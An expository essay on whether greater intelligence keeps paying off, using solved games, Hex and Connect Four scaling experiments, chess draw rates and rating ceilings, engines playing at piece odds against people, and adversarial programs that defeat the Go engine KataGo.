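# Closed and Open-Ended Task Worlds: Whether Greater Intelligence Always Has More to Gain

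## What would it mean for a smarter agent to have nothing left to gain?

A task world is a setting in which an agent acts and gets a score for the result. The agent may be a person, a company or a computer program, and the setting may be a board game, an exam, a market or a war. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn by trial and error, the setting is usually called the "environment" and the score the "reward". In some task worlds extra ability soon stops improving the score, while in others it seems that a more able agent can keep finding better results or new problems. People who solve games, build learning machines, simulate evolution or study economic growth have all run into the question of whether greater intelligence always has more to gain.

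In tic-tac-toe, greater intelligence does not always have more to gain. Two players take turns marking the squares of a three-by-three grid, X first, and whoever gets three marks in a row wins. Each of the nine squares can be empty, X or O, which makes 3⁹ = 19,683 ways to fill the board, most of which cannot arise in a real game. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook on game-playing programs, gives the number of legal positions as 5,478. If rotations and reflections of the same board count once, only 765 remain, few enough for a patient person to go through in a weekend.

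Because the board is symmetrical, X has only three distinct opening moves: a corner, the middle of a side, or the centre. O has a safe reply to each, and a wrong reply loses. Suppose X takes the top-left corner and O takes the middle of the top row. X takes the centre, threatening to complete a diagonal, so O has to block in the bottom-right corner. X then takes the bottom-left corner, which threatens both the left-hand column and the other diagonal, and O can block only one. Players call this double threat a fork, and most of the skill in the game is in making and preventing forks. If O instead answers the corner with the centre, X can take the opposite corner and O the middle of a side. Every move after that is a forced block, and the game ends in a draw.

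Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's 1972 tic-tac-toe program followed eight rules, in order of priority: win if you can, block if you must, make a fork, prevent a fork, then take the centre, the corner opposite your opponent's, any corner, or any side. A careful child can learn these rules, and when both players follow them the game always ends in a draw, even though only 3 of the 138 possible finished boards are draws, counting rotations and reflections as the same board.

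A genius could not beat such a child on the board. Every move leads to one of the 765 positions, and in each position that the child allows to arise, the child knows a reply that holds the draw. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, an article on whether people can foresee the strategies of a smarter agent, makes the same point, on the condition that the agent can act only by marking squares. A player who could also bribe the opponent would have options beyond the moves on the board.

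### Perfect play

Working backwards from the ends of the game rules out the possibility that the right trick is still undiscovered. This procedure is called minimax, and a small example from Plaat's textbook shows how it works. Ann moves first and has three options. Bob then has three replies to each, and the game ends after his move. Every ending has a number, which Ann wants to be high and Bob wants to be low.

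| Ann's move | Endings Bob can choose from | Bob's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 6, 1, 2 | 1 |
| Middle | 3, 4, 2 | 2 |
| Right | 1, 6, 5 | 1 |

Ann should play the middle move, and the game is worth 2 to her. Two of the nine endings would give her 6, but Bob will never let her reach them. Ann cannot get more than 2 from an opponent who replies correctly, however clever she becomes.

Tic-tac-toe works the same way with more layers. Each finished board has a value of +1 if X has won, −1 if O has won and 0 for a draw. We then work backward one move at a time, giving each position the best value that the player to move can reach from it. The empty board has a value of 0. A player plays perfectly if none of their moves worsens the result they could force against a flawless opponent, such as by turning a win into a draw or a draw into a loss.

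The method carries over to any finite two-player game in which the players take turns, both see the whole position, and nothing depends on chance. Some of these games need an extra step. In Nine Men's Morris, an old board game, pieces can slide back and forth, so a naive program in a won position might repeat positions forever without winning. Gévay and Danner (2014), in *Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris*, handled this by also recording how many moves each win would take. They had to split the game into parts, the largest of which held about 603 million positions.

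### Ceilings, headroom and ratings

A task's ceiling is the best result that any agent, however capable, could get. The value of a solved game is one example. Headroom is C − s, the gap between the ceiling C and an agent's score s. Returns to intelligence are how much s rises with each increase in ability or computing power. A child who knows the eight rules has no headroom against a flawless opponent, so the returns to making that child cleverer are zero.

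Outside small games, the ceiling is usually a guess. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 26 long engineering tasks, including designing an aircraft and speeding up database software. It scores a result r as (r − b)/(c − b), cut off at 0 and 1, where b is the starting solution's result and c is the ceiling. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, averaged 54.6%, which is 45.4 points below the maximum score. But only six of the 26 ceilings are exact answers, such as solving every chess puzzle. Another six are estimated engineering limits, four add a margin to the best known result, eight come from a model or a reference solution, and two are targets the task designers picked. Some of these ceilings may be out of reach, and agents may one day beat others.

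The gap between agents' scores and the ceiling also depends partly on which tasks the designers choose. Cole and colleagues rejected tasks on which a leading agent already got two-thirds of the way to the ceiling. *EdgeBench* (2026), another collection of test tasks for AI agents, also includes only tasks that no current agent can saturate, many of which have no known best solution. A large gap on such tests is therefore weak evidence about how much room for improvement there is in ordinary work.

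Competitive games raise a different difficulty, since a result depends on the opponent as well as the player. The usual answer is the Elo rating, which chess federations use. It turns the gap between two ratings into an expected score, counting a win as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating)/400))

Equal ratings give an expected score of 0.5. For a player who is 500 points ahead, the exponent is −500/400 = −1.25. Ten to that power is about 0.056, so the expected score is 1/(1 + 0.056), or about 0.95. The stronger player should therefore collect about 95 points from 100 games, which could mean 95 wins and 5 losses or 90 wins and 10 draws, since the formula treats them the same.

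In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 programs to play Hex, a game of connecting opposite sides of a board, by having them play against themselves. In the middle of the range of training computation, each tenfold increase added roughly 500 Elo points. Ratings then leveled off because the best programs had reached perfect play. Jones set the rating of a flawless Hex program at zero, so a program rated −500 had exactly 500 points left to gain.

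Ordinary ratings lack that fixed point. Adding 100 to everyone's rating changes no predictions, so ratings don't show an improvement that all players share. Chess players may have improved in this way after a much stronger free chess program came out in September 2020. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (Ben-Moshe and Genesove, 2026) compares games from before and after the release, 3.9 million in all. The share of draws rose from about 24% to 28%, as one would expect if players had improved, while the median rating fell from 1951 to 1928. The paper estimates that players rated 2000 in the later period drew about as often as players rated 2144 had earlier. It has no data on the moves or on who used the program, so it can only infer the program's role from the timing.

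Headroom therefore depends on the task, the opponents and the scoring rule, not on the agent alone. *Show, Don't Tell* (Carvalho, Knap and Pollice, 2024) reports that a perfect tic-tac-toe program wins 99.6% of its games against an opponent who moves at random. The same program would win none against the careful child. A perfect player scored on the share of games not lost is at the ceiling against every opponent, but may still have room to improve if only wins count. Gévay and Danner note that a Nine Men's Morris program that only protects the theoretical result draws many games even against novices. A small change to the rules can also move the ceiling. If both tic-tac-toe players may place either mark, and whoever completes a line wins, the first player can force a win.

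### Three ways the gains can end

An agent's score can reach the maximum possible, as in tic-tac-toe. Correspondence chess, in which players may have weeks for each move and may consult computers, seems close to that limit. Glickman (2025), in *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities*, puts the share of draws between top-rated players at about 95% and explains that Elo ratings at that level stagnate as a result. This shows that strong players can now gain little against each other, though it doesn't prove that perfect chess is a draw.

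Gains can also end because the next one would take too much computation. In principle, minimax would solve chess as it solves tic-tac-toe. But Plaat works with an estimate of 10⁴⁷ positions, and at a billionth of a second each, checking them all would take about 3 × 10³⁰ years, some 10²⁰ times the age of the universe. The standard shortcut, alpha-beta pruning, skips lines of play that cannot affect the answer. At its best it examines only about a thousand endings out of a million, but that reduction is still far too small for chess.

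The cost of further improvement can matter well before it becomes astronomical. On five of the OWE-Bench tasks, doubling the time allowed raised the scores of two leading models by 10 points but left them 50 points short of the ceiling. On two of those tasks, one more hour in a fresh run added half a point. Whether that gain justifies the extra hour depends on how much the hour costs and how valuable the improvement is.

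Finally, new tasks can run out. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) imagine someone reading every encyclopedia article on elliptic curve cryptography. The reader keeps learning until the last article makes sense, and then has nothing new to read. Their real example is AdA, an agent trained in a simulated world with 25 billion task variants. After about a month of training, its behaviour showed little that was new. They attribute this both to the limited richness of the tasks and to the size of AdA's neural network, so a lack of new tasks only partly explains it.

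These endings can look identical on a graph of score against effort, because the line goes flat in each case. But cheaper computing can remove a cost barrier and can't raise a ceiling, while a shortage of tasks lasts only until someone invents more. The line can also go flat because the agent has stopped learning, even though a better agent would still have something to gain. The questions that follow, on games, computation, mathematics, evolution, luck and the economy, each test one or more of these endings.

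### Closed worlds, inexhaustible worlds and open-ended systems

The likely ending depends a good deal on the kind of world. A closed world has fixed rules and goals and a finite number of possible situations. Tic-tac-toe and Go are both closed worlds, though Go has roughly 10¹⁷⁰ positions. Every closed world has a ceiling, because a finite number of situations allows only a finite number of ways to play, and at least one of them must be the best. Finding it may take more resources than anyone has.

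Arithmetic is an inexhaustible world. Its rules fit on a page and never change, yet it contains infinitely many distinct problems. An agent can do no better on any one of them than get the right answer, but it can always try another. But an endless supply of problems doesn't guarantee that greater intelligence will always help. There are infinitely many long multiplications, and an agent that has mastered the method needs only more time and paper to do the bigger ones.

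An open-ended system keeps producing things that an observer finds new and can learn from. Technology is the usual example, since one invention makes possible others that nobody had listed beforehand. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes the real world as open-ended in this sense, but as a premise for training AI agents, not a finding.

The boundary between closed and open-ended worlds is blurry because what counts as new depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, as open-ended from a human point of view. As it trained, it kept finding ways to win that expert players had not foreseen and could then study. But Go is a closed world, so an observer able to search all of it would have found nothing new in those games.

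## What happens to performance as a game nears perfect play?

Nobody can search all of Go, but researchers have worked out the best possible performance in several games far larger than tic-tac-toe. In these games we can see how players' results change as they approach a known limit.

An ultra-weak solution to a game gives the result of perfect play from the starting position, but not how to achieve it. For example, the first player wins Hex on a board of any size if both players play perfectly. Hex can't end in a draw, so one player must have a winning strategy. Suppose it were the second player. The first player could then place a stone anywhere and follow that strategy as if moving second, since an extra stone never hurts its owner. Both players can't win, so the winning strategy must belong to the first player. This proof doesn't show what the strategy is, and nobody knows it for large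 boards.

A weak solution adds a method that guarantees this result from the starting position against any opponent, with a reasonable amount of computing. The careful child's eight rules for tic-tac-toe amount to a weak solution. A strong solution gives the right result for every position that can arise, including those that only bad play would reach.

### Checkers and Othello

Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions. A team at the University of Alberta began working on it in 1989 and weakly solved it in 2007, showing that perfect play leads to a draw, as grandmasters had suspected for decades.

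The team worked backward from the end of the game to build a database of the result of every position with ten or fewer pieces, about 39 trillion in all. Other programs searched forward from the start until they reached positions in the database. Captures are compulsory in checkers, so pieces leave the board quickly and the two searches meet sooner. The forward search examined roughly 10¹⁴ positions, or one in every five million possible positions.

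Such a small share was enough because the proof doesn't need the exact value of every position. For example, if Black opens by moving a piece from square 9 to square 13, White has seven replies. The team proved that one of them leads to a draw, so White can get at least a draw. For the other six, the team only had to show that Black doesn't lose. Black might win after some of them, but that doesn't matter because White can avoid them. The same reasoning reduces the work at every later move. Tournament checkers has roughly 300 three-move openings, and the team needed to solve only 19.

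*Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) reached the same result for Othello, a game of trapping and flipping the opponent's discs that has roughly 10²⁸ positions. Takizawa first listed the 2,958,551 distinct positions that can arise after ten moves and had a strong Othello program, Edax, estimate the result of each. He then picked 2,587 whose estimates, if all correct, would prove that the game is a draw. He checked them by solving about 1.5 billion positions from later in the game, and all the estimates were correct. The search covered about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ positions, or one in every 7 billion.

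Takizawa's program never loses, but it may not take advantage of an opponent's blunder. The checkers proof also doesn't always show how to win after the other side makes a mistake. Takizawa suggests the name "semi-strong" for a solution that always finds the best move, and leaves that for future work.

### The climb to perfect play in Hex

Hex is a good game for studying the approach to perfect play because the board can be any size. Jones trained about 200 programs on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 using AlphaZero, a method in which a neural network improves by playing against itself with the help of a search through possible moves. The networks ranged from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots from different stages of training and rated them by having them play each other, with 1,024 games per pair. The best snapshots won about half their games against MoHex,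 a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9.

The curve has the same shape on every board. With very little training computation, the programs play no better than random. Their rating then rises by about 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase in computation, until it levels off at perfect play. There were no sudden jumps of the kind Jones had wondered about, where a program seems to have hit on some key idea.

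On the straight part of the curve, doubling a player's computation adds about 150 Elo points, enough to win about 70% of games against an opponent with half as much. Doubling it on the flat part adds nothing. Jones rounds the 70% to two-thirds and compares it to a contest in which each player draws as many random numbers as their computation allows and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws wins that contest two-thirds of the time, though Jones admits that the resemblance may be a coincidence.

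The gap between random and perfect play grows with the size of the board. Jones says it grows by 500 Elo for each step in board size, say from 5×5 to 6×6, but the fitted curve in the same paper has it growing by only 270, from about 240 on the 3×3 board to about 1,860 on the 9×9 board. The lower figure agrees better with the roughly 2,000 points that Jones mentions elsewhere for 9×9. On either figure, the room for improvement is a property of the game, since a player who moves at random is equally unskilled on every board but has far more to gain on a large one.

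As boards get larger, the computation needed for perfect play grows much faster than the room for improvement. Each step in board size multiplies the computation by about seven. Going from 3×3 to 9×9 takes six steps, so the larger board needs about 118,000 times as much computation, while the room for improvement is about eight times as large on the fitted curve. Even so, Jones needed less than three hours on one graphics card to train a perfect 9×9 player. If the pattern continued to 19×19, a size that some people play, the same card would need nearly 100,000 years. Jones couldn't test boards larger than 9×9 because there was no perfect player to compare with.

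Jones also found that a program can gain strength from more computation either in training or during the game. On the 9×9 board, a program with ten times as much training needed only about a fifteenth of the computation during play to reach the same rating. Neither method can improve a program beyond perfect play.

### Connect Four and Pentago

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, ran a similar experiment on two other games. In Connect Four, players drop discs into an upright grid and try to get four in a row, with at most seven possible moves each turn. In Pentago, they try to get five in a row and end each turn by rotating a quarter of the board, which gives them up to 288 options. Despite this difference, each tenfold increase in training computation added about 220 Elo points in both games, and each tenfold increase in network size,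 given ample training, added about 350.

In Connect Four, the straight-line relationship between network size and rating held until the programs were within about 10 Elo points of a perfect solver. For Pentago, Neumann and Gros had no player that was perfect throughout the game, so they used their own best program with ten times as much search per move and took its early moves from a four-terabyte database of optimal play. The Pentago ratings flattened out near the level of this stand-in, which may be slightly below perfection.

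If other games behave this way, it is hard to tell from a program's progress that a ceiling is close. Someone who had seen only the straight part of the Connect Four line could not have predicted whether the next tenfold increase would bring another 220 points or almost none.

The slope is harder to generalize from one game to another. Hex programs gained more than twice as much from each tenfold increase in computation as the other two groups, and Neumann and Gros don't know why. The difference could come from the games themselves or from the design of the networks, since Jones increased both depth and width while Neumann and Gros increased only width.

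Steady gains in Elo also produce uneven gains in results. A player who is 1,000 points ahead of an opponent already has an expected score of 99.7%, and another 500 points raises that only to 99.98%, so gains against a weak opponent become very small long before perfect play. Against a perfect opponent, most of the gain comes near the end. Climbing from 1,000 points below perfection to 500 below raises the expected score from 0.3% to 5%, and the last 500 points raise it to the maximum of 50%.

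### Chess without a perfect player

Nobody has solved chess, so we can't measure how far the best players are from perfect play, but we can look at how often they draw. If perfect play leads to a draw, players close to perfection should draw nearly all their games. This now happens in correspondence chess, where players may consult engines (chess-playing programs). The last row below comes from Tani's (2025) *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, an official report to the International Correspondence Chess Federation. The other figures come from CCLA, an American correspondence chess league.

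| World championship final | Years | Games on record | Draws | Share drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1950–53 | 85 | 22 | 26% |
| 10th | 1978–84 | 120 | 52 | 43% |
| 20th | 2004–11 | 105 | 71 | 68% |
| 30th | 2017–19 | 136 | 127 | 93% |
| 32nd | 2020–22 | 136 | 119 | 88% |
| 33rd | 2022–25 | 136 | 126 | 93% |

The remaining wins have little to do with better chess. In the final of the 32nd World Correspondence Chess Championship, one player lost 13 of his 16 games, and only four of the other 120 games had a winner. The new champion, Jon Edwards, won two games. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023), he attributes one of those wins to a clerical error. In another game, he manoeuvred for 37 moves to make his opponent advance a single pawn. He believed he could force it forward again, but not within 50 moves, and chess rules allow a player to claim a draw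 after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. He therefore had to try something else, and the game ended in a draw.

All ten wins in the 33rd final came about because one player, a former world champion, died during the event. Ten people shared the title. In August 2026, the 34th final was a little over half finished, and every completed game had been a draw (Tani, 2026, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*).

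Even this many draws don't prove that the players are perfect. They rely on the same few engines, so both players in a game may miss a winning idea that a stronger opponent might find.

### Why engine tournaments start from lopsided positions

Engines have the same trouble beating one another, so the organisers of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) start games from openings that give one side a comfortable advantage, instead of from the normal position. According to a tournament report republished by the African Chess Confederation, the engines had become so good that only heavily biased openings could separate them. The engines play each opening twice, swapping sides, and the better engine should win more often with the advantage or avoid losing more often without it.

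Openings are hard to choose because both games end in draws if the advantage is too small, and the favoured side wins both if it is too large. In the 2026 final, for example, Stockfish and a newcomer called Reckless each won with White from the same opening. According to *Season 27 superfinal statistics* (2025), a specialist named Jeroen Noomen picked the openings for that season's final and left the engines almost no freedom to vary them.

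Draws have become less common in the 100-game finals of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), according to results listed by the chess news site Chessdom. Stockfish, an engine that has won twelve seasons in a row, drew 81 games in the final that ended in February 2019. It drew 43 in the 2025 final, beating Leela Chess Zero by 36 wins to 21, and 36 in the 2026 final, beating Reckless by 41 wins to 23. Chessdom describes each season's Stockfish as clearly stronger than the last, so the drop in draws is probably due to openings that favor one side more heavily, rather than to weaker play.

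Playing each opening twice also allows a rough check on how far an engine is from perfect. A flawless player would score at least one point from every pair of games, because it would at least draw both games if the opening is a theoretical draw, and would win with the winning side if there is one. Reckless scored 41 points from 50 pairs, nine short of that minimum. Each pair can account for at most one missing point, so Reckless must have made a mistake that changed the result in at least nine pairs. We can't determine from the totals how many mistakes Stockfish made.

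How much extra strength matters therefore depends heavily on the starting position. Among the best players, it hardly affects results from the normal position but still decides games that start near the border between a draw and a win. The correspondence federation seems to be taking up the idea, as a contributor to Uski's forum thread *ICCF tries to value draws* points to a new high-level correspondence tournament with TCEC-style imposed openings.

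### How high would a perfect chess player be rated?

Even today's engines don't have a single rating to start from. *Stockfish vs Reckless (TCEC Season 29 Replay)*, a post by Kovaci on a computer chess forum, covers a 2026 tournament in which Stockfish 18 was rated 3,032 and its predecessor, Stockfish 17.1, was rated 3,015. *Leela Chess Zero vs Stockfish*, a blog post about the 2021 TCEC final, gives Stockfish a rating of 3,639. The later ratings are about 600 points lower because the two lists are anchored at different levels, not because Stockfish has become weaker.

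Estimates for perfect chess are much further apart than that. Some extrapolate from draw rates. Stronger players draw more often, so if chess is a theoretical draw, the rating at which every game is drawn might be the rating of perfect play. Jeremy Rutman fitted a straight line to human and engine games and got about 5,240. A reader who commented on Friedel (2026), *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, had tried a similar method with engine games around 2010 and got between 3,700 and 3,800. Friedel suggests about 4,000 because a strong enough player can always steer the game to a draw. His argument supports a ceiling, but not that particular number.

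This method is flawed because the share of draws depends on more than strength. In the TCEC finals, the openings made it fall by more than half even as the engines improved. A straight line is also an odd choice for a quantity that can't pass 100%, since the curve may bend as it nears that limit.

Another approach uses search depth, the number of single moves that an engine looks ahead. In a 2013 experiment, Ferreira had the engine Houdini play 24,000 games against itself at depths from 6 to 20. Each extra move of depth added about 66.3 Elo points, and Ferreira put the depth-20 version at 2,894 on the human scale. Most games end within 80 single moves, so an engine that looked 80 moves ahead could search to the end of most games. At that rate, the extra 60 moves would raise the rating to about 6,870.

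Hex and Connect Four offer some support for the straight line, because each extra move of depth multiplies the computation by a roughly constant factor. But those games also showed that the line can stop with hardly any warning. Ferreira's data don't show that it continues to depth 80, and an engine might play perfectly at half that depth. The estimate also depends heavily on the choice of 80. Games between engines average about 128 single moves, and using that figure raises the estimate to about 10,050.

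We can also calculate an upper limit on the rating of perfect play. If a player picks at random among three sensible moves each turn, and only one of them keeps the draw, the chance of drawing a 40-move game against a perfect opponent is (1/3)⁴⁰, or about one in 10¹⁹. Under the Elo formula, this corresponds to a gap of about 7,750 points. Magnus Carlsen, whose peak of 2,882 is the highest human rating ever, is surely better than this hypothetical player, so perfect play should be rated below about 10,600. The same calculation with a player who chooses among all 35 or so legal moves gives a limit of around 25,000. The true figure could be far lower than either, because many positions have several moves that keep the draw.

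The lowest well-argued limit on the rating of perfect chess play comes from *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025), the notes of a University at Buffalo seminar on chess statistics. They suggest that Stockfish 17, playing at a slow pace and varying its moves a little, could probably score at least 25% against any opponent. An expected score of 25% corresponds to a gap of 191 rating points, so no player could be rated much more than 191 points above Stockfish. This would put perfect play in the 3,800s at most. The notes treat 3,500 to 4,000 as the reasonable range.

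The seminar also tried to estimate the rating of perfect play by extrapolating from two measures of move quality, but neither estimate was sound. Players with higher ratings more often choose the move an engine ranks first, and extending that trend to 100% agreement gives a rating above 5,000. They also make smaller errors on average, but extending that trend to zero error gives only about 3,200, which the best engines have already exceeded. According to the notes, the first method fails because leading engines agree on the best move only about 75% of the time, so full agreement with one of them is not perfect play. The second fails because the engine that judged the moves played at only 3,100 to 3,200, so it could not reliably recognise anything better.

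The higher estimates for perfect play fit poorly with how often top-level games are drawn. Stockfish's 2021 rating of about 3,640 offers a rough comparison, although the scales don't match exactly. If perfect play were rated 6,870, Stockfish could expect one point from about 120 million games against it. At 5,240, it could expect one point from about 10,000. Either rating implies that a perfect player would beat Stockfish practically every time, with either colour. That is hard to believe when engine-assisted players can hardly win at all from the normal starting position. If a perfect player won one game in five against today's best and drew the rest, the gap would be only about 70 points.

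The high figures come from adding up many small gaps between players of similar strength. The Elo system assumes that such gaps add up, so that a long enough chain of slightly better players ends in one who always beats the first. This assumption fails when the weaker player can hold a draw. An estimate below 4,000 therefore seems the most believable for games from the normal starting position, though the 25% behind the seminar's limit is an informed guess.

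Two perfect players can also have different ratings. In a drawn position, many moves keep the draw, and a perfect player may choose any of them. One that chooses at random would set a strong opponent few problems and might be rated barely above the engines it faced, while one that looks for the move most likely to cause a mistake could be rated much higher.

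## Can a stronger player still gain from a game that perfect play would draw?

A player who exploits an opponent's likely mistakes, which perfect play ignores, picks the move with the highest expected score against that opponent. This can even be a move that would lose against perfect play, if the opponent is very unlikely to find the refutation.

In tic-tac-toe, all nine opening moves lead to a draw with perfect play, so a perfect player may choose any of them. But some openings give a weaker opponent more chances to go wrong. Suppose O picks the first reply at random. After a corner opening, only the centre holds the draw, so seven of the eight replies lose. After an opening in the centre or on a side, four of the eight lose. X gets a winning position 87.5% of the time by always opening in a corner, but only two-thirds of the time by opening on a random square.

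In chess, a perfect player that picks at random among drawing moves could score lower against a weak player than a strong but imperfect engine would. In an invented example, the weak player makes a losing mistake on 1% of moves in quiet positions and on 5% in complicated ones, and each game lasts 40 moves. If the perfect player drifts into quiet positions, it wins about a third of its games and draws the rest, for about 67 points from 100 games. Against an engine that keeps the game complicated, the weak player makes a losing mistake in 87% of games. Even if the engine loses one game in 20 through its own mistakes, it scores about 89 points. Against a flawless opponent, however, the perfect player scores 50 points and the engine about 47.

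### An amateur against Stockfish without its queen

The difference matters most in odds chess, where the stronger player starts with pieces missing. A player without a queen is almost certainly lost against perfect play. In a lost position, every move has the same theoretical value, so only the opponent's likely mistakes make one move better than another. Grandmaster Larry Kaufman makes this point in the forum thread *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match* (2024), where he says that a 1% chance of a win or draw is better than a 0.001% chance.

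In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* (2023), the blogger titotal tested how large a handicap an ordinary player needs against a top engine. With a rating of about 1100, titotal could expect to beat Stockfish 14 about once in 1.3 million games without a handicap.

| Missing from Stockfish's side | titotal's results |
|---|---|
| Queen | Lost one game in ten |
| Two bishops | Won about half |
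| Rook | Lost about 20 games before the first draw, and needed about 30 more for the first win |
| Knight | Lost every game |

The winning method was simply to avoid blunders and exchange pieces at every opportunity, so that the extra queen counted for more and Stockfish had fewer pieces to set traps with. The missing rook helped less because rooks start in the corner and usually join the game late, and by then Stockfish had often won back most of the difference.

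titotal concluded that some imbalance of resources will defeat any level of intelligence, and used this to question the idea that people would inevitably lose a conflict with a much smarter AI. The post concedes that secrets, inventions and betrayal, which chess lacks, would favour the smarter side.

Readers replied that Stockfish was the wrong engine for the test. It looks for the best move against the best replies, and its developers don't train it to start without a queen. One reader wondered whether databases of online games could produce an engine with a superhuman ability to trick people in handicap games. Engines built to play people at odds appeared in 2024. According to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024), its queen-odds program performed like a player rated 2000 to 2700, depending on the time allowed. This undercuts much of the experiment, since titotal's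 wins partly reflect how badly Stockfish suits the task.

### Training and searching for human mistakes

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source engine that learned chess mainly through self-play. For handicap games, its developers first tried contempt, a setting that makes the engine treat its opponent as weaker than itself. This worked for small handicaps, but the engine played worse as more of its pieces were removed. Without its bishops, the network seemed to play as if they were still on the board.

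The developers then trained special networks. Kaufman explains in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that they start from a strong existing network and generate 100,000 to 500,000 games in which Leela starts down a piece or more and plays a network trained to imitate people. Another developer in the thread adds that the two sides never swap colours. So the new network learns handicap play for one colour and human play for the other, which helps it find moves that people tend to miss.

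*Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) changes how the engine predicts its opponent's replies. An ordinary search examines a reply more often once it turns out to be strong, so the longer the search runs, the more the imagined opponent resembles a perfect player. Joshi's method stops this adjustment after a set number of visits and then keeps choosing replies in the proportions reached so far. With a limit of five, if four visits went to a tempting mistake and one to the right reply, later visits will pick the mistake 80% of the time. The engine's own moves still get the full search.

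The table gives the share of queen-odds games that each method won against the same opponent.

| Positions searched per move | Ordinary search | Joshi's search |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

Raising the ordinary search from 800 positions to 20,000 made the results worse, because the engine increasingly accounted for replies that this opponent would not find. Extra computation helped only when the engine modeled its opponent realistically. Joshi reports that the new search also added about 150 Elo points against people online.

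The resulting style can look reckless. Grandmaster Matthew Sadler observes that an engine giving odds often has to accept an even worse position, for example by sacrificing more pawns, to create winning chances.

But exploiting human weaknesses may not explain all of the improvement. In the thread *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025), one player suggested that the programs choose the trickiest move rather than the strongest, and would probably do worse against other engines. Kaufman disagreed, arguing that a player who is behind should avoid even exchanges against anyone, since it is better to be behind by 9 to 8 than by 5 to 4. He expected the odds programs to be better than normal engines at playing from behind against any opponent, though by a smaller margin against traditional engines. So some of the gain from the special networks probably comes from better play in unfamiliar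 positions.

### How much material can skill replace?

Engines have become much better at playing without a knight. Marcogio9 (2024) reports in *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* that an older engine, Komodo Dragon, won 3 games, drew 8 and lost 10 across three such matches against grandmasters. Leela, with the same handicap, won 14 games, drew 2 and lost 2 in an unofficial match against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, played with 15 minutes each plus 10 seconds a move.

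In May 2025, the knight-odds version of Leela, which starts without a knight, beat Hikaru Nakamura, then ranked second in the world, by 14–2 in online blitz games, where each player has only a few minutes (*Man and machine*, The Spectator, 2025). Nakamura then played Leela without one of its rooks and lost 9½–4½, despite having the first move in eight of the 14 games. He drew an even faster match against Leela without its queen, Kaufman reports.

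People do much better with more time. In November 2025, 19 players in Jerusalem played Leela at a classical time control of 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move, with prize money for wins and draws. In the 31 games Leela started without a rook, it won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* puts its performance rating, the rating that would normally produce such a score, at 2321. Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once on a home computer.

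Nobody beat Leela with less than 97% accuracy on a measure based on Stockfish's evaluation of the moves, and some players lost with 90–92%. But Leela often lets opponents repeat moves for a draw when the opening goes badly, because it plays as if they were strong enough to score 50% at the given handicap. Weaker players took these draws, while stronger ones played on. A player can therefore lose points by overestimating an opponent as well as by underestimating one.

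The Leela Chess Zero project estimates from these games that a classical match against Leela would be even for a player rated about 2400 with an extra rook, or about 2600 with an extra knight. In blitz at rook odds against top grandmasters, Leela's performance rating was about 2900, nearly 600 points higher than in Jerusalem.

A 2026 challenge tested a larger handicap, with Leela playing without its queen and its opponent without one knight. Leela played more than 400 games, mostly against international masters and grandmasters, with three minutes per player plus one second a move. Only Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster rated above 2700 in blitz, came out ahead, by 20–14. Wins against Leela took more than 70 moves on average, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). Opponents who were far ahead still had to avoid mistakes for a long time, often with only seconds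 left.

These results support both sides of the argument about whether intelligence can overcome a material disadvantage. Skill can make up for a missing rook against a strong player, and for far more against a weak one. According to the forum thread *LeelaPieceOdds* (2024), players rated below 1500 may need an extra queen and two rooks to win, depending on the time allowed. But every player can win with a large enough handicap. At the extreme, no amount of skill can win, because a lone king can't give checkmate. The break-even points short of that extreme have moved as engines improved, so they show what today's programs can overcome, not the most that any program could.

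The value of extra material also depends on the player's skill. Kaufman, quoted by titotal, estimates that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to an international master, about 600 to a player rated 1800, and perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old. A beginner will soon lose a piece by mistake anyway, so resources and skill are not simply interchangeable.

### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak opponents

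The people who lost to Leela were far from perfect players, so their mistakes are unsurprising. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for exploitable mistakes in KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any person. They trained an adversary, a program meant only to beat one fixed version of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network for the move it would play in any position, but it had no access to the network's internal settings and played only legal moves.

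The first adversary exploited a scoring rule to make KataGo end the game too early. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead, but a simple ban on early passing stopped it completely. A second adversary, trained with about 14% as much computation as KataGo, won 97% of its games when KataGo used 4,096 steps of search per move, which makes KataGo much stronger than the best human players. Even with ten million steps per move, which can take over an hour, KataGo lost 72% of 50 games.

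The second adversary lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the end, often until one move before the capture. Yet the adversary loses to amateurs. This creates a cycle in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, professionals would easily beat those amateurs, and the amateurs beat the adversary. No single Elo scale can represent such a cycle.

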